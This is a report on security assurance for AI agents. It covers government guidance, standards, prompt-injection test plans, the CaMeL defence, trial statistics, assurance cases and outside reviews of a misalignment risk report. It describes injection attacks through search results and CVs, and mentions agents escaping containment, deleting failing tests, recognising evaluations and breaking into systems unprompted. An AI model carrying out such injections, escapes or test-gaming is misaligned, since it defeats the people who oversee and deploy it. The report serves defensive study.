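These interests are a reason to give test results more weight than the number of organisations that recognise the certificate. They do not make the standard wrong, and somebody has to pay for independent testing.

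In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC itself recommended something narrower than a general certificate. It said that for important or high-risk uses of AI, institutions should reach a documented conclusion about each specific deployment. It also said that the reviewers should be functionally independent, and that an institution without the necessary skill, independence or access to evidence should bring in outside assessors. AIUC would be well placed to sell such assessments, but it said the rules need not prescribe any particular certification framework.

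### The six agencies' guidance

ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. The agencies come from the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so their advice is likely to influence what those countries' governments expect of suppliers, although it is not binding.

The agencies want organisations to model threats when they plan to deploy an agent, using up-to-date lists such as OWASP's and MITRE ATLAS. Organisations should then use the threat models to choose test scenarios, and revise them as attackers' methods change. Outsiders should regularly review any system whose agents have powerful privileges. Besides STPA-Sec, the agencies recommend a related method called CAST, which investigators use after an incident to find causes in the system as a whole. CAST would suit the July break-in at Hugging Face, which is partly explained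 by how staff responded to a correct warning from the monitoring.

Much of the guidance is a long list of good practices. It leaves much for the team to decide, as a comparison with the maintenance team's requirements for the password leak shows.

| The team's requirement | Closest recommendation from the agencies | What the team had to add |
|---|---|---|
| No working password in anything the agent can open | Replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete | A search for forgotten passwords, by an independent tester |
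| Connections only to three listed hosts | Human approval for outgoing network traffic; tools from an approved list | The hosts, and a test with a hostile script in place of the model |
| An alert within 60 seconds | Monitoring that triggers alerts or pauses | The time limit and the unannounced drills |
| The password works nowhere 15 minutes after an alert | Incident response procedures that staff have tested | The time limit and the list of services to check |

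The agencies mostly recommend functions and leave readers to set their own assurance requirements. That is reasonable for advice meant for everyone from hospitals to defence contractors, but a company could adopt every recommendation in the middle column and still not know whether its password would leak.

The most restrictive advice is in the introduction, where the agencies say organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest that organisations consider dropping repetitive tasks that have little value. The maintenance agent reads private source code and deploys software to customers, so its work goes beyond low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The company could comply by limiting the agent to sorting bug reports and drafting fixes for parts of the product that handle no personal data, but it would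 lose most of the benefit it wanted.

The guidance does not apply the limit consistently. It also recommends requiring both agreement among several agents and a person's approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if nobody gave agents high-stakes work. The agencies presumably know that many organisations already do, since they observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

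The agencies acknowledge that existing evaluation methods may give different results after small changes of wording, vary from one scenario to another and only partly reflect real conditions. They conclude that this can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". They add that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

This admission complicates another recommendation, that organisations should extend an agent's independence in stages and use continuous evaluation to decide when to begin the next stage. If evaluations cannot reliably validate an agent's security, a good result is a weak reason to give the agent more access. The maintenance team could rely less on such results by extending access only where a limit outside the model, such as the network filter, would contain a failure. The agencies close with similar advice, that organisations should put resilience,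 reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until methods mature.

### American work on agents

The US government has so far concentrated on gathering evidence and adapting its existing catalogue of controls. In its January 2026 request for information, NIST divided the new risks from agents into three classes:

1. Attacks that use hostile data, either during training or while the agent is working. Indirect prompt injection belongs here.
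2. Models in which somebody has deliberately planted a backdoor.
3. Models that nobody has compromised but that still threaten security, for instance by pursuing the wrong objective or exploiting a loophole in their instructions.

The third class matters because a conventional security standard could easily leave it out. It covers the agents that broke into Hugging Face six months later, which no outsider had hijacked. NIST asked only about agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and it excluded the use of agents for cyberattacks. It also asked what documentation model developers should give to companies that build agents with their models, a practical problem for anyone who rents a model and cannot inspect it.

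NIST accepted comments until 9 March and in May published AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that security concerns are holding back adoption. Most also thought that basic cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

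AI 800-5 summarises opinions and sets no requirements. The respondents chose to reply, and NIST had specifically invited developers, deployers and security researchers, so their agreement is good evidence of what the industry would accept but weaker evidence of how serious the threats are.

The requirements are supposed to come from overlays to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay selects and adjusts controls for a particular kind of system. NIST (2025) released a concept paper and a proposed action plan that August, with separate use cases for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and AI developers. It also opened a public channel for discussing the overlays as they developed.

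Separate overlays for single and multiple agents make sense because a team of agents can fail even when each member works correctly. But the concept paper was a plan for writing controls, so a company cannot implement or audit it. Until NIST finishes the overlay for its kind of system, a company that follows the catalogue has to select and adjust the controls itself.

### European and British requirements

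In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. ETSI, a European standards organisation, developed it into EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*. The six agencies include both in their reading list.

The standard's thirteen principles run from design to the disposal of data and models. Several resemble what the maintenance team has already done. Developers and operators must analyse threats, including AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning, and must repeat the analysis when they add or change a setting. They must give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. Developers must test a system before release, and the standard recommends independent testers. It treats a major update as a new version that must be tested again, much as certain events reopen a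 requirement in the team's template.

EN 304 223 sets a baseline for AI in general, so its users have to work out how it applies to a shared memory or a remote tool server. For example, a team could argue either way about whether a rewritten tool description counts as a major update.

The EU's AI Act is law, but its articles on oversight and robustness apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Those articles would probably cover the recruiter's CV scorer in David C's example, but probably not an agent that repairs ordinary business software.

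Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limitations, stay alert to the tendency to trust automated results too much, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it safely. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned models and inputs designed to make a model make mistakes.

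Article 15 very likely covers prompt injection, though it does not name it, because a line hidden in a CV is an input designed to make the model err. How much resistance is "appropriate" is much less clear. Attack success rates for the same model vary widely with the test method, so a provider could make a vulnerable CV scorer look compliant by choosing the method that gives the lowest rate.

Article 14 has a similar weakness. Letting a recruiter override every score satisfies part of it, but a recruiter who sees only "92 out of 100" has no reason to override a score that a hidden line produced. The provider would need to show the recruiter the text that most influenced the score, or use ordinary code to flag text that is invisible on the page.

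The EU has postponed these obligations from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into other products, according to *EU AI Act delays some rules, but others take effect* (Salivio, 2026). The transparency rules in Article 50, which include a requirement to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot, took effect as planned.

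The amendments also affect who has to supply evidence. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, describes what happens when a company turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a general office agent to screen applicants. The original provider must then hand over the technical documentation needed to assess conformity, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. This would help with the problem NIST raised about rented models. However, the duty does not apply if the original provider expressly specified that nobody may change the system into a high-risk one, and a cautious provider could put that in its standard terms.

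Providers of high-risk systems must still monitor them after release. The European Commission no longer has to set a compulsory template for the monitoring plan, but it must issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. Providers of standalone systems will then have three months before their obligations begin, so those who wait for the template will have little time to build the logging their plan depends on.

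### Extending old frameworks or writing new ones

The six agencies want organisations to manage AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks. They argue that AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats. A separate discipline could divide old and new weaknesses between two teams, while an attacker uses both. Schellman argues for AIUC-1 on the grounds that an agent's wrong action can trigger others across connected systems, a risk that older AI governance frameworks were not designed to address.

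OWASP's work offers some support to both sides. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), released in September, links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and ISO. The existing frameworks therefore have plenty that is relevant to AI. But these links are also matches between lists, and a relevant control may still fail against an agent. Four controls from SP 800-53 show where the trouble lies:

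| Existing control | What still works for an agent | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Fewer permissions mean less damage | The agent's needs differ from job to job, so its permissions should too |
| Input validation | Code can restrict a field to a list of error codes | No fixed rule can recognise every hostile instruction in free text |
| Change control | Staff review each new version of the code | The review must also cover tool descriptions, memory and the model |
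| Non-repudiation | A log proves which agent acted | The log must also link the action to the request and text that led to it |

Three of the four controls need extending, and only input validation fails in an important way. This evidence suggests that the respondents to NIST were about right, and that most companies would do better to adapt their existing framework than to run a second one beside it. The main argument for a new standard is speed. Buyers are choosing agents now and can already ask for AIUC-1, while NIST's overlays must first go through public discussion. A new standard can also properly cover failures among several agents, which fit awkwardly into controls written for single systems.

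### Starting from a checklist or from the threat model

A checklist takes little work to use, lets a buyer compare suppliers, and draws on experience with more systems than any one team has seen. It also helps a team notice requirements it has forgotten. The maintenance team listed its activity logs as an asset but never wrote a requirement for them. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve every request to delete them. A team that worked only from its own scenarios could have discovered the omission during an investigation, after the logs were gone.

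Those who prefer to start from the threat model reply that a checklist encourages people to stop once every box is ticked. It also reflects what its writers knew at the time. The six agencies warn that OWASP's list for language models and MITRE ATLAS may miss attacks unique to agents. OWASP had published a separate list for agents five months earlier, and the agencies include it in their reading list. But the eight gaps in AIUC-1 show that certification can lag behind even a public list.

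The maintenance team should write its scenarios and requirements before comparing them with the checklists, because a checklist influences what people look for. An analyst who begins with "restrict unsafe tool calls" may examine the tools, find them properly restricted and never ask who would benefit from a change to the login code. The team should then explain any checklist item without a matching scenario and any scenario without a matching item. The logs would turn up as an item without a scenario. The request to remove the limit on wrong passwords would turn up as a scenario without an item, so the team would have to design its own test for it.

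## Evidence that the requirements are met

The maintenance team still needs a test for the request to remove the limit on wrong passwords, because no checklist supplies one. It also needs evidence that its requirements about the password leak are met. Some of that evidence will come from tests and some from how the system is built, and someone must then argue that the evidence is enough.

### From threat scenarios to a test plan

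*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) derives a test plan for NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant from a threat model. A user uploads documents and asks for a report. The assistant searches the documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary with further searches and formats the result, always in that order.

Researchers at NVIDIA and the security company Lakera wrote each scenario as a record with fixed fields for where the attack enters, where testers measure its effect, what the attacker wants and how to score success. In one scenario, the attacker uses text in a search result to try to make the report include a link that carries the user's email address. The attack scores 1 if the link contains the user's details, 0.5 if the link appears without them and 0 otherwise.

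The size of the plan follows from four choices:

- 22 scenarios × 21 attacks × 5 runs = 2,310 runs
- 2,310 runs × 3 measuring points = 6,930 measurements

Each scenario had one baseline attack and 20 attacks adapted to that scenario, partly by people and partly by Lakera's automated attacker. The researchers repeated every attack five times because the model's output varies. They measured the effect after the first summary, after the refinement and in the final report.

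The testers put hostile text straight into the search results instead of planting a document and waiting for the search to find it. This makes it much easier to see which component stopped an attack, but it also means the scores assume that the assistant has already retrieved the hostile text. To get the full likelihood, a team has to multiply the score by the chance of retrieval. That chance is close to 1 for the maintenance agent, because the agent reads every bug report.

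| Where the hostile text entered | Mean risk score after the first summary | Mean risk score in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Search results | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Attacks through search results lost more than half their effect as the assistant rewrote its material. Attacks in the user's own request did not weaken, probably because every later stage still works towards what the user asked for. The paper says the last two stages reduced the risk from search results by 68% and 65%, but that would lower the score from 0.38 to about 0.04. Since 0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 ≈ 0.17, those percentages look like the share of the risk that remained after each stage.

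The maintenance team should not count on the same fading. Hostile text may drop out each time a report is rewritten, but rewriting cannot undo a command that the agent has already run on the build machine. The averages also don't show that at least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios. When the researchers added rules to the final stage's prompt against unrelated links and text, the average score in four scenarios fell by about half, but at least one attack still succeeded completely in each of them. Such a system might meet a requirement that the average stay below 0.2, but it would not meet a requirement that no report contain an attacker's link.

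The scoring also needs checking, because a language model, GPT-4.1, scored most of the results. On a sample of 99 final reports, its score was identical to a human's in 76.8% of cases, too low in 14.1% and too high in 9.1%, so it slightly underestimated the attacks. In a second experiment, with 2,200 requests for harmful content, the measured success rate was 24% with one judge model and 21% with another. Prompt rules and a small filtering model together cut the 24% rate to 3.7%, a much larger difference than the one between the two judges.

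The maintenance team can copy the method but not the figures. The scenarios include no misuse of tools, because NVIDIA's assistant can only search and write, and no attacks spread over several conversations. The main experiment also did not measure how much useful work the assistant still did.

### Counting a violated objective as a break-in

A penetration tester usually proves success with a stolen password, administrator access or a copied database. In the lockout case the tester would have none of these to show, because the agent and the engineer used only the permissions they were supposed to have. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, proposed in July that such a case should count. By their definition, an attacker has penetrated a system if they can feasibly induce AI behaviour that violates one of its operational objectives,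 under a stated threat model. Their procedure has six steps, which the maintenance team could apply as follows:

1. **Define the objective.** No release weakens the login protection unless a security specialist has approved the change.
2. **Map the behaviour that affects it.** This includes the agent's choice of fix, its edits and the summary it writes for the engineer.
3. **Identify where an attacker can exert influence.** Any registered user can file a report and attach a log.
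4. **Define failure.** A version with a higher limit, or none, goes to customers without the specialist's approval.
5. **Run the scenarios.** Testers file differently worded reports several times each, and the usual engineers review the results without knowing which reports are tests. The release system sends approved changes to a copy of the product that no customer uses.
6. **Report the evidence.** The report links the wording to the edit, the approval and the harm. It gives the number of trials, the success rate, the model version and the tool permissions.

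Allahbakhsh and colleagues distinguish five possible results.

| Result | In the lockout test |
|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | Reports repeatedly get the limit removed from a release |
| Conditional penetration | This happens only when a busy engineer approves several changes at once |
| Behavioural susceptibility | The agent removes the limit, but the release system always stops the change |
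| Model failure unrelated to security | The agent breaks the login page while fixing something else |
| No observed penetration | None of the tested reports weakens a release |

Allahbakhsh and colleagues point out that the last result shows only that the tested scenarios did not succeed under the stated assumptions.

The proposal rests on a definition and an invented example, in which a security assistant downgrades a serious incident, so nobody yet knows whether testers who use it find more problems. It depends heavily on the first step, because a tester cannot report the violation of an objective that nobody wrote down or one as vague as "the system should be safe". The fourth result is also a problem for agents, because the procedure may send a finding to the quality team when no attacker is involved, such as when the maintenance agent deletes a failing test of its own accord. No attacker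 directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face either. The team should keep such findings in its threat model, whoever does the repair.

### How many clean trials support a claim

Suppose a requirement states that fewer than 1% of hostile reports may lead to a harmful release, and the team runs n tests without a single failure. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of that clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

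(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For a bound of 1%, n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so the team needs 299 trials without a failure, or considerably more if one trial fails.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate under 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Failure rate under 1% | 299 | 473 |
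| Failure rate under 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The 95% figure describes the test procedure. If the true rate were 1% or more, a clean run of 299 trials would happen less than 5% of the time. The team must therefore choose the number of trials in advance and keep failed batches in the record. Suppose the true rate is 1%, and the team makes a cosmetic change to the prompt after each failed batch and starts again. Over ten batches, it has about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean batch of 299, even though the rate is still 1%.

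Repeated runs of the same attack may not be independent. NVIDIA's plan gives 105 runs for each scenario, and 105 clean independent runs would support a bound of 2.8%. But those runs consist of 21 attacks, each repeated five times. If an attack that fails once nearly always fails again, the 105 runs provide little more evidence than 21 independent runs, for which the bound is 13.3%. The three measuring points don't increase n either, because they belong to the same run.

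A judge that misses real failures also weakens the bound. If it misses one failure in ten, a true failure rate of 1% appears as 0.9%, and the team needs 332 clean trials instead of 299 for the same bound.

Even a perfect calculation covers only the kinds of attack the testers sampled, and it describes an attack chosen at random, whereas an adaptive adversary deliberately picks the worst case. If the testers choose at random from a pool of 1,000 hostile reports, one of which always works while the rest never do, the average failure rate is 0.1%. The claim of under 1% is then true, but 299 trials would miss the working report about 74% of the time. An attacker who tries the reports one by one finds it after about 500 attempts on average, and can then succeed every time by reusing it.

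The team has to count attackers instead of attempts to make a statistical claim about adaptive adversaries. If ten independent red teams each spend two weeks on the system and all fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar teams that would succeed is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. Because this bound is weak for twenty team-weeks of skilled work and doesn't apply to a better-funded team, evidence from the design is worth having.

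### Evidence from the design

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, a year after they released AgentDojo. It builds on Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. For example, an employee might ask an office agent to send the quarterly figures to the client whose address is in the latest meeting notes.

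1. A planning model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: open the notes, extract the address, find the figures, send them.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It gives the notes to a second, quarantined model that has no tools and can only return a value, in this case an address.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it.
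4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy. If an outsider could have edited the notes, the policy can refuse to send confidential figures to an address taken from them, or ask the employee first.

Text planted in the notes never reaches the planning model, so it cannot add a step such as "delete the archive". According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only alter the value of a variable, and the labels exist to control what happens to that value. This limit holds even if the attacker controls the quarantined model completely, so nobody has to estimate how often that model resists injection.

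The guarantee holds only if the interpreter works correctly and sees every tool call, as the monitor must in David and colleagues' proof. The employee's request must also be genuine, the labels must be accurate, and the policy must forbid the harmful flow. A false value can still do harm without breaking any policy. For example, if the planted text changes the date of a meeting, the employee receives the wrong date even though the system worked as designed.

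The approach would only partly protect the maintenance agent. Its engineers want it to read a bug report and work out what to change, so a stranger supplies the substance of the task. CaMeL could set in advance which tools the agent uses and where data may go, which would help with the password leak, but it would not detect that removing the login limit is a bad repair.

Agents that plan before reading complete somewhat fewer tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls this comparable performance and notes that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's injections. A loss of seven tasks in a hundred is modest for an agent that moves money. It may seem large to a team whose agent only drafts replies, and whose tasks could depend on untrusted text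 more than the benchmark's do.

Later work has strengthened the design and found its limits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python prevents strong guarantees about where information flows, because a program can change the type of a value, inspect its own code or jump elsewhere when an error occurs. For example, if secret text causes an error that skips the next step, anyone who can see which steps ran learns something about the secret. The paper proposes a purpose-built language with security labels in its type system, so that a checker could reject many bad plans before they run.

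*CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. A checker can then examine a plan in advance for violations such as "the agent sends an email after opening the payroll file". It can also check liveness, meaning that something required eventually happens, such as a notice after every change to a calendar.

Foerster and colleagues extended the approach in 2026 to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent has to plan for many possible screens, so its plan contains branches, and an attacker who alters a button or a message can steer the agent down a legitimate but wrong branch. Separating the planner from the screen does not prevent this attack, which they named branch steering, because the attacker injects no instruction. Their agents also kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, a much larger loss than CaMeL's on AgentDojo.

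*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to multi-agent systems. In its example, a prompt injection in a database first reaches the agent that queries the database and then the agent that coordinates the work. Both must treat the text as untrusted, so the labels have to stay attached when the text passes between them. The paper predicts that the design will reduce task completion less as models get better at writing plans. That is plausible, but a team should measure the reduction on its own tasks.

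Evidence by design still requires tests, but these test ordinary code. A script can replace the model, as in the containment test. In this test, the script always returns the value that would most help an attacker, and the tester confirms that the interpreter refuses every forbidden call.

### A small assurance case

An assurance case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Safety engineers have used similar documents for decades in industries such as nuclear power and rail.

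Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed a stricter version, Assurance 2.0, since 2020. They want the people writing a case to explain, at each step of the argument, why the smaller claims are sufficient for the larger one, and to look for defeaters, which are reasons a step may fail. The writers must then answer each defeater with a change to the system or new evidence, or record it as a residual doubt and explain why they can accept it. A finished case should be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the decision.

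The containment requirement for the password leak suits a small assurance case. The main claim is that no program on the build machine can send data to an unlisted host. The argument is that data could reach such a host only by avoiding the network filter, getting through it, or passing through a listed host. The case rules out each route, then shows that the result applies to the system now in use.

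| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic goes through the filter | A hostile script tries every program on the machine | Name lookups may go around it. To find a host's address, the machine queries a name server, and the query can carry a stolen password to a server the attacker runs | Allow lookups of listed names only, then run the script again |
| The filter refuses unlisted hosts | The log names the rule behind each refusal | The script itself may be faulty, so that its connections would have failed anyway | Confirm first that the same script can reach a listed host |
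| No listed host forwards data | A monthly attempt to get out through the package store | The store may have a flaw that nobody knows about, as OpenAI's did in July | Residual doubt: watch for unusual requests, and name the person who accepted the risk |
| The running system is the one that was tested | A check of versions and rules before each job | The provider may change the rented model under the same name | The script took the model's place, so the results do not depend on the model's version |

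The name lookup is a defeater of the claim itself, because the claim is false if lookups bypass the filter. The faulty script would make the evidence worthless, though the claim might still be true. Authors tend to overlook this second kind of defeater because a clean log looks the same whether or not the script works.

The team can also add its doubts about the four claims to get an upper limit on its doubt about the main claim. If it puts 2% doubt on each of the first, second and fourth claims and 10% on the third, the doubt about the main claim is at most 2 + 2 + 10 + 2 = 16%. Unlike multiplication, this sum is valid whether or not the claims are independent, provided that the four claims together imply the main one. The percentages are only judgements, but they suggest that more work on the package store would reduce the doubt most.

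The case does not cover data that leaves through a permitted message, such as a password encoded in a series of error lookups. This kind of leak needs a separate claim. A reader who sees only the title "containment" could easily assume that the case covers it.

### Outsiders examine an argument

People who write a case want it to succeed, so they are badly placed to find its defeaters. Outsiders have examined Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Its part on misaligned models, which pursue goals that their developer did not intend, has much the same form as an assurance case. The eight main claims in that part include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, that safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from several sources, and that the threat modelling is sufficient.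 Anthropic also lists limitations, such as that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. In Assurance 2.0's terms, these are defeaters that Anthropic identified in its own case.

In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the best guess of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) was that the report's conclusion was right and the risk as of July was low. They accepted this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

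There is agreement on the verdict, but the reasons for it matter more because they determine how long it will last. A case that rests on limited capabilities expires when a sufficiently capable model arrives. It must then rest on the claims about alignment and safeguards, which the reviewers did not think were strong enough to support it.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could not check the underlying data. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The published review was critical, but because Anthropic held a veto, readers cannot tell whether a harsher one would have been published.

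METR's other reviews of Anthropic's arguments show more clearly that outside reviewers can affect an argument as well as judge it. In March, METR (2026) examined the report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model might recognise when it was being tested, which would weaken the evidence from the model's good behaviour. In May, METR (2026) found that an argument about the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. After each review, METR expected Anthropic to publish a revised version.

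METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. METR had access to a private version of the report and extensive non-public data, and again agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But it considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The maintenance team cannot commission a review on that scale, but it can put the same question to whoever examines its containment case. The reviewer should state whether they accept the conclusion, which claims persuaded them and which they would set aside. If they accept the conclusion only because today's agent is not capable enough to find a way through the package store, the team should record that as an assumption that will not hold for long.

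### What should reopen a case

Ghosh and colleagues warn that changes to a model, tool or piece of code can make a risk assessment obsolete soon after it is finished. Repeating every test after every change would be safe but impractical, and a team that tried would probably give up. The team therefore needs to know which evidence each change affects.

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that can stand |
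|---|---|---|
| New model, version or reasoning setting | Hijacking rates; tests of whether engineers catch bad changes, because the new model writes different summaries | Results from scripts that took the model's place, if nothing else has changed |
| New tool, or a new description of an old one | Hijacking rates; the containment test, because the tool may open another way out | Drills of the staff on call, if the tool is covered by the same alerts |
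| Wider permission | Ratings of impact and reversibility; every test that assumed the agent lacked the permission | Rates of obeying hostile text, as a measure of susceptibility but no longer of harm |
| New source of text, including memory | Hijacking rates; the search for stray passwords | Tests of the release system |
| New judge or scoring rule | Comparisons with earlier results | The stored transcripts, which the new judge can score again |
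| A working attack elsewhere, or an unexplained incident | Any claim that the attack would contradict | Claims that do not depend on the broken safeguard |

METR's review means the first row needs a qualification. A hostile script tests only the routes its author knew, and OpenAI's agents got out in July through previously unknown flaws. When a much more capable model arrives, the team should ask a tester to extend the script and recheck the claim that the script covers whatever the agent might attempt.

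The harness's check before each job can catch many of these changes. But a trigger like "a significant increase in capability" requires judgement, and METR's November review shows that informed people can disagree about whether a model has already crossed such a threshold. The team can give one person the authority to reopen the case on suspicion, without first settling that disagreement.

A smaller retest may be enough after a minor change, such as a small edit to the standing instructions. In that case, 59 trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was under 5%. This would catch a serious deterioration but would not support the original claim of under 1%, so the record must show the weaker figure until the team runs the full test again.

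Small changes can also combine to create new risks. Suppose the team gives the agent a tool that reads customers' emails, and a month later gives it permission to post on the public website. If the team tests each change only for its direct effects, it may not notice that the agent can now publish private data from the emails. A full review at fixed intervals, perhaps every quarter, covers such combinations.

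An open case needs consequences, or people will have little reason to close it quickly. If the check before a job finds an untested model or permission, the harness could withdraw the agent's access to the release system and limit it to drafting repairs. The engineers would immediately lose some convenience, and the agent would regain its access once the missing evidence was in the file.
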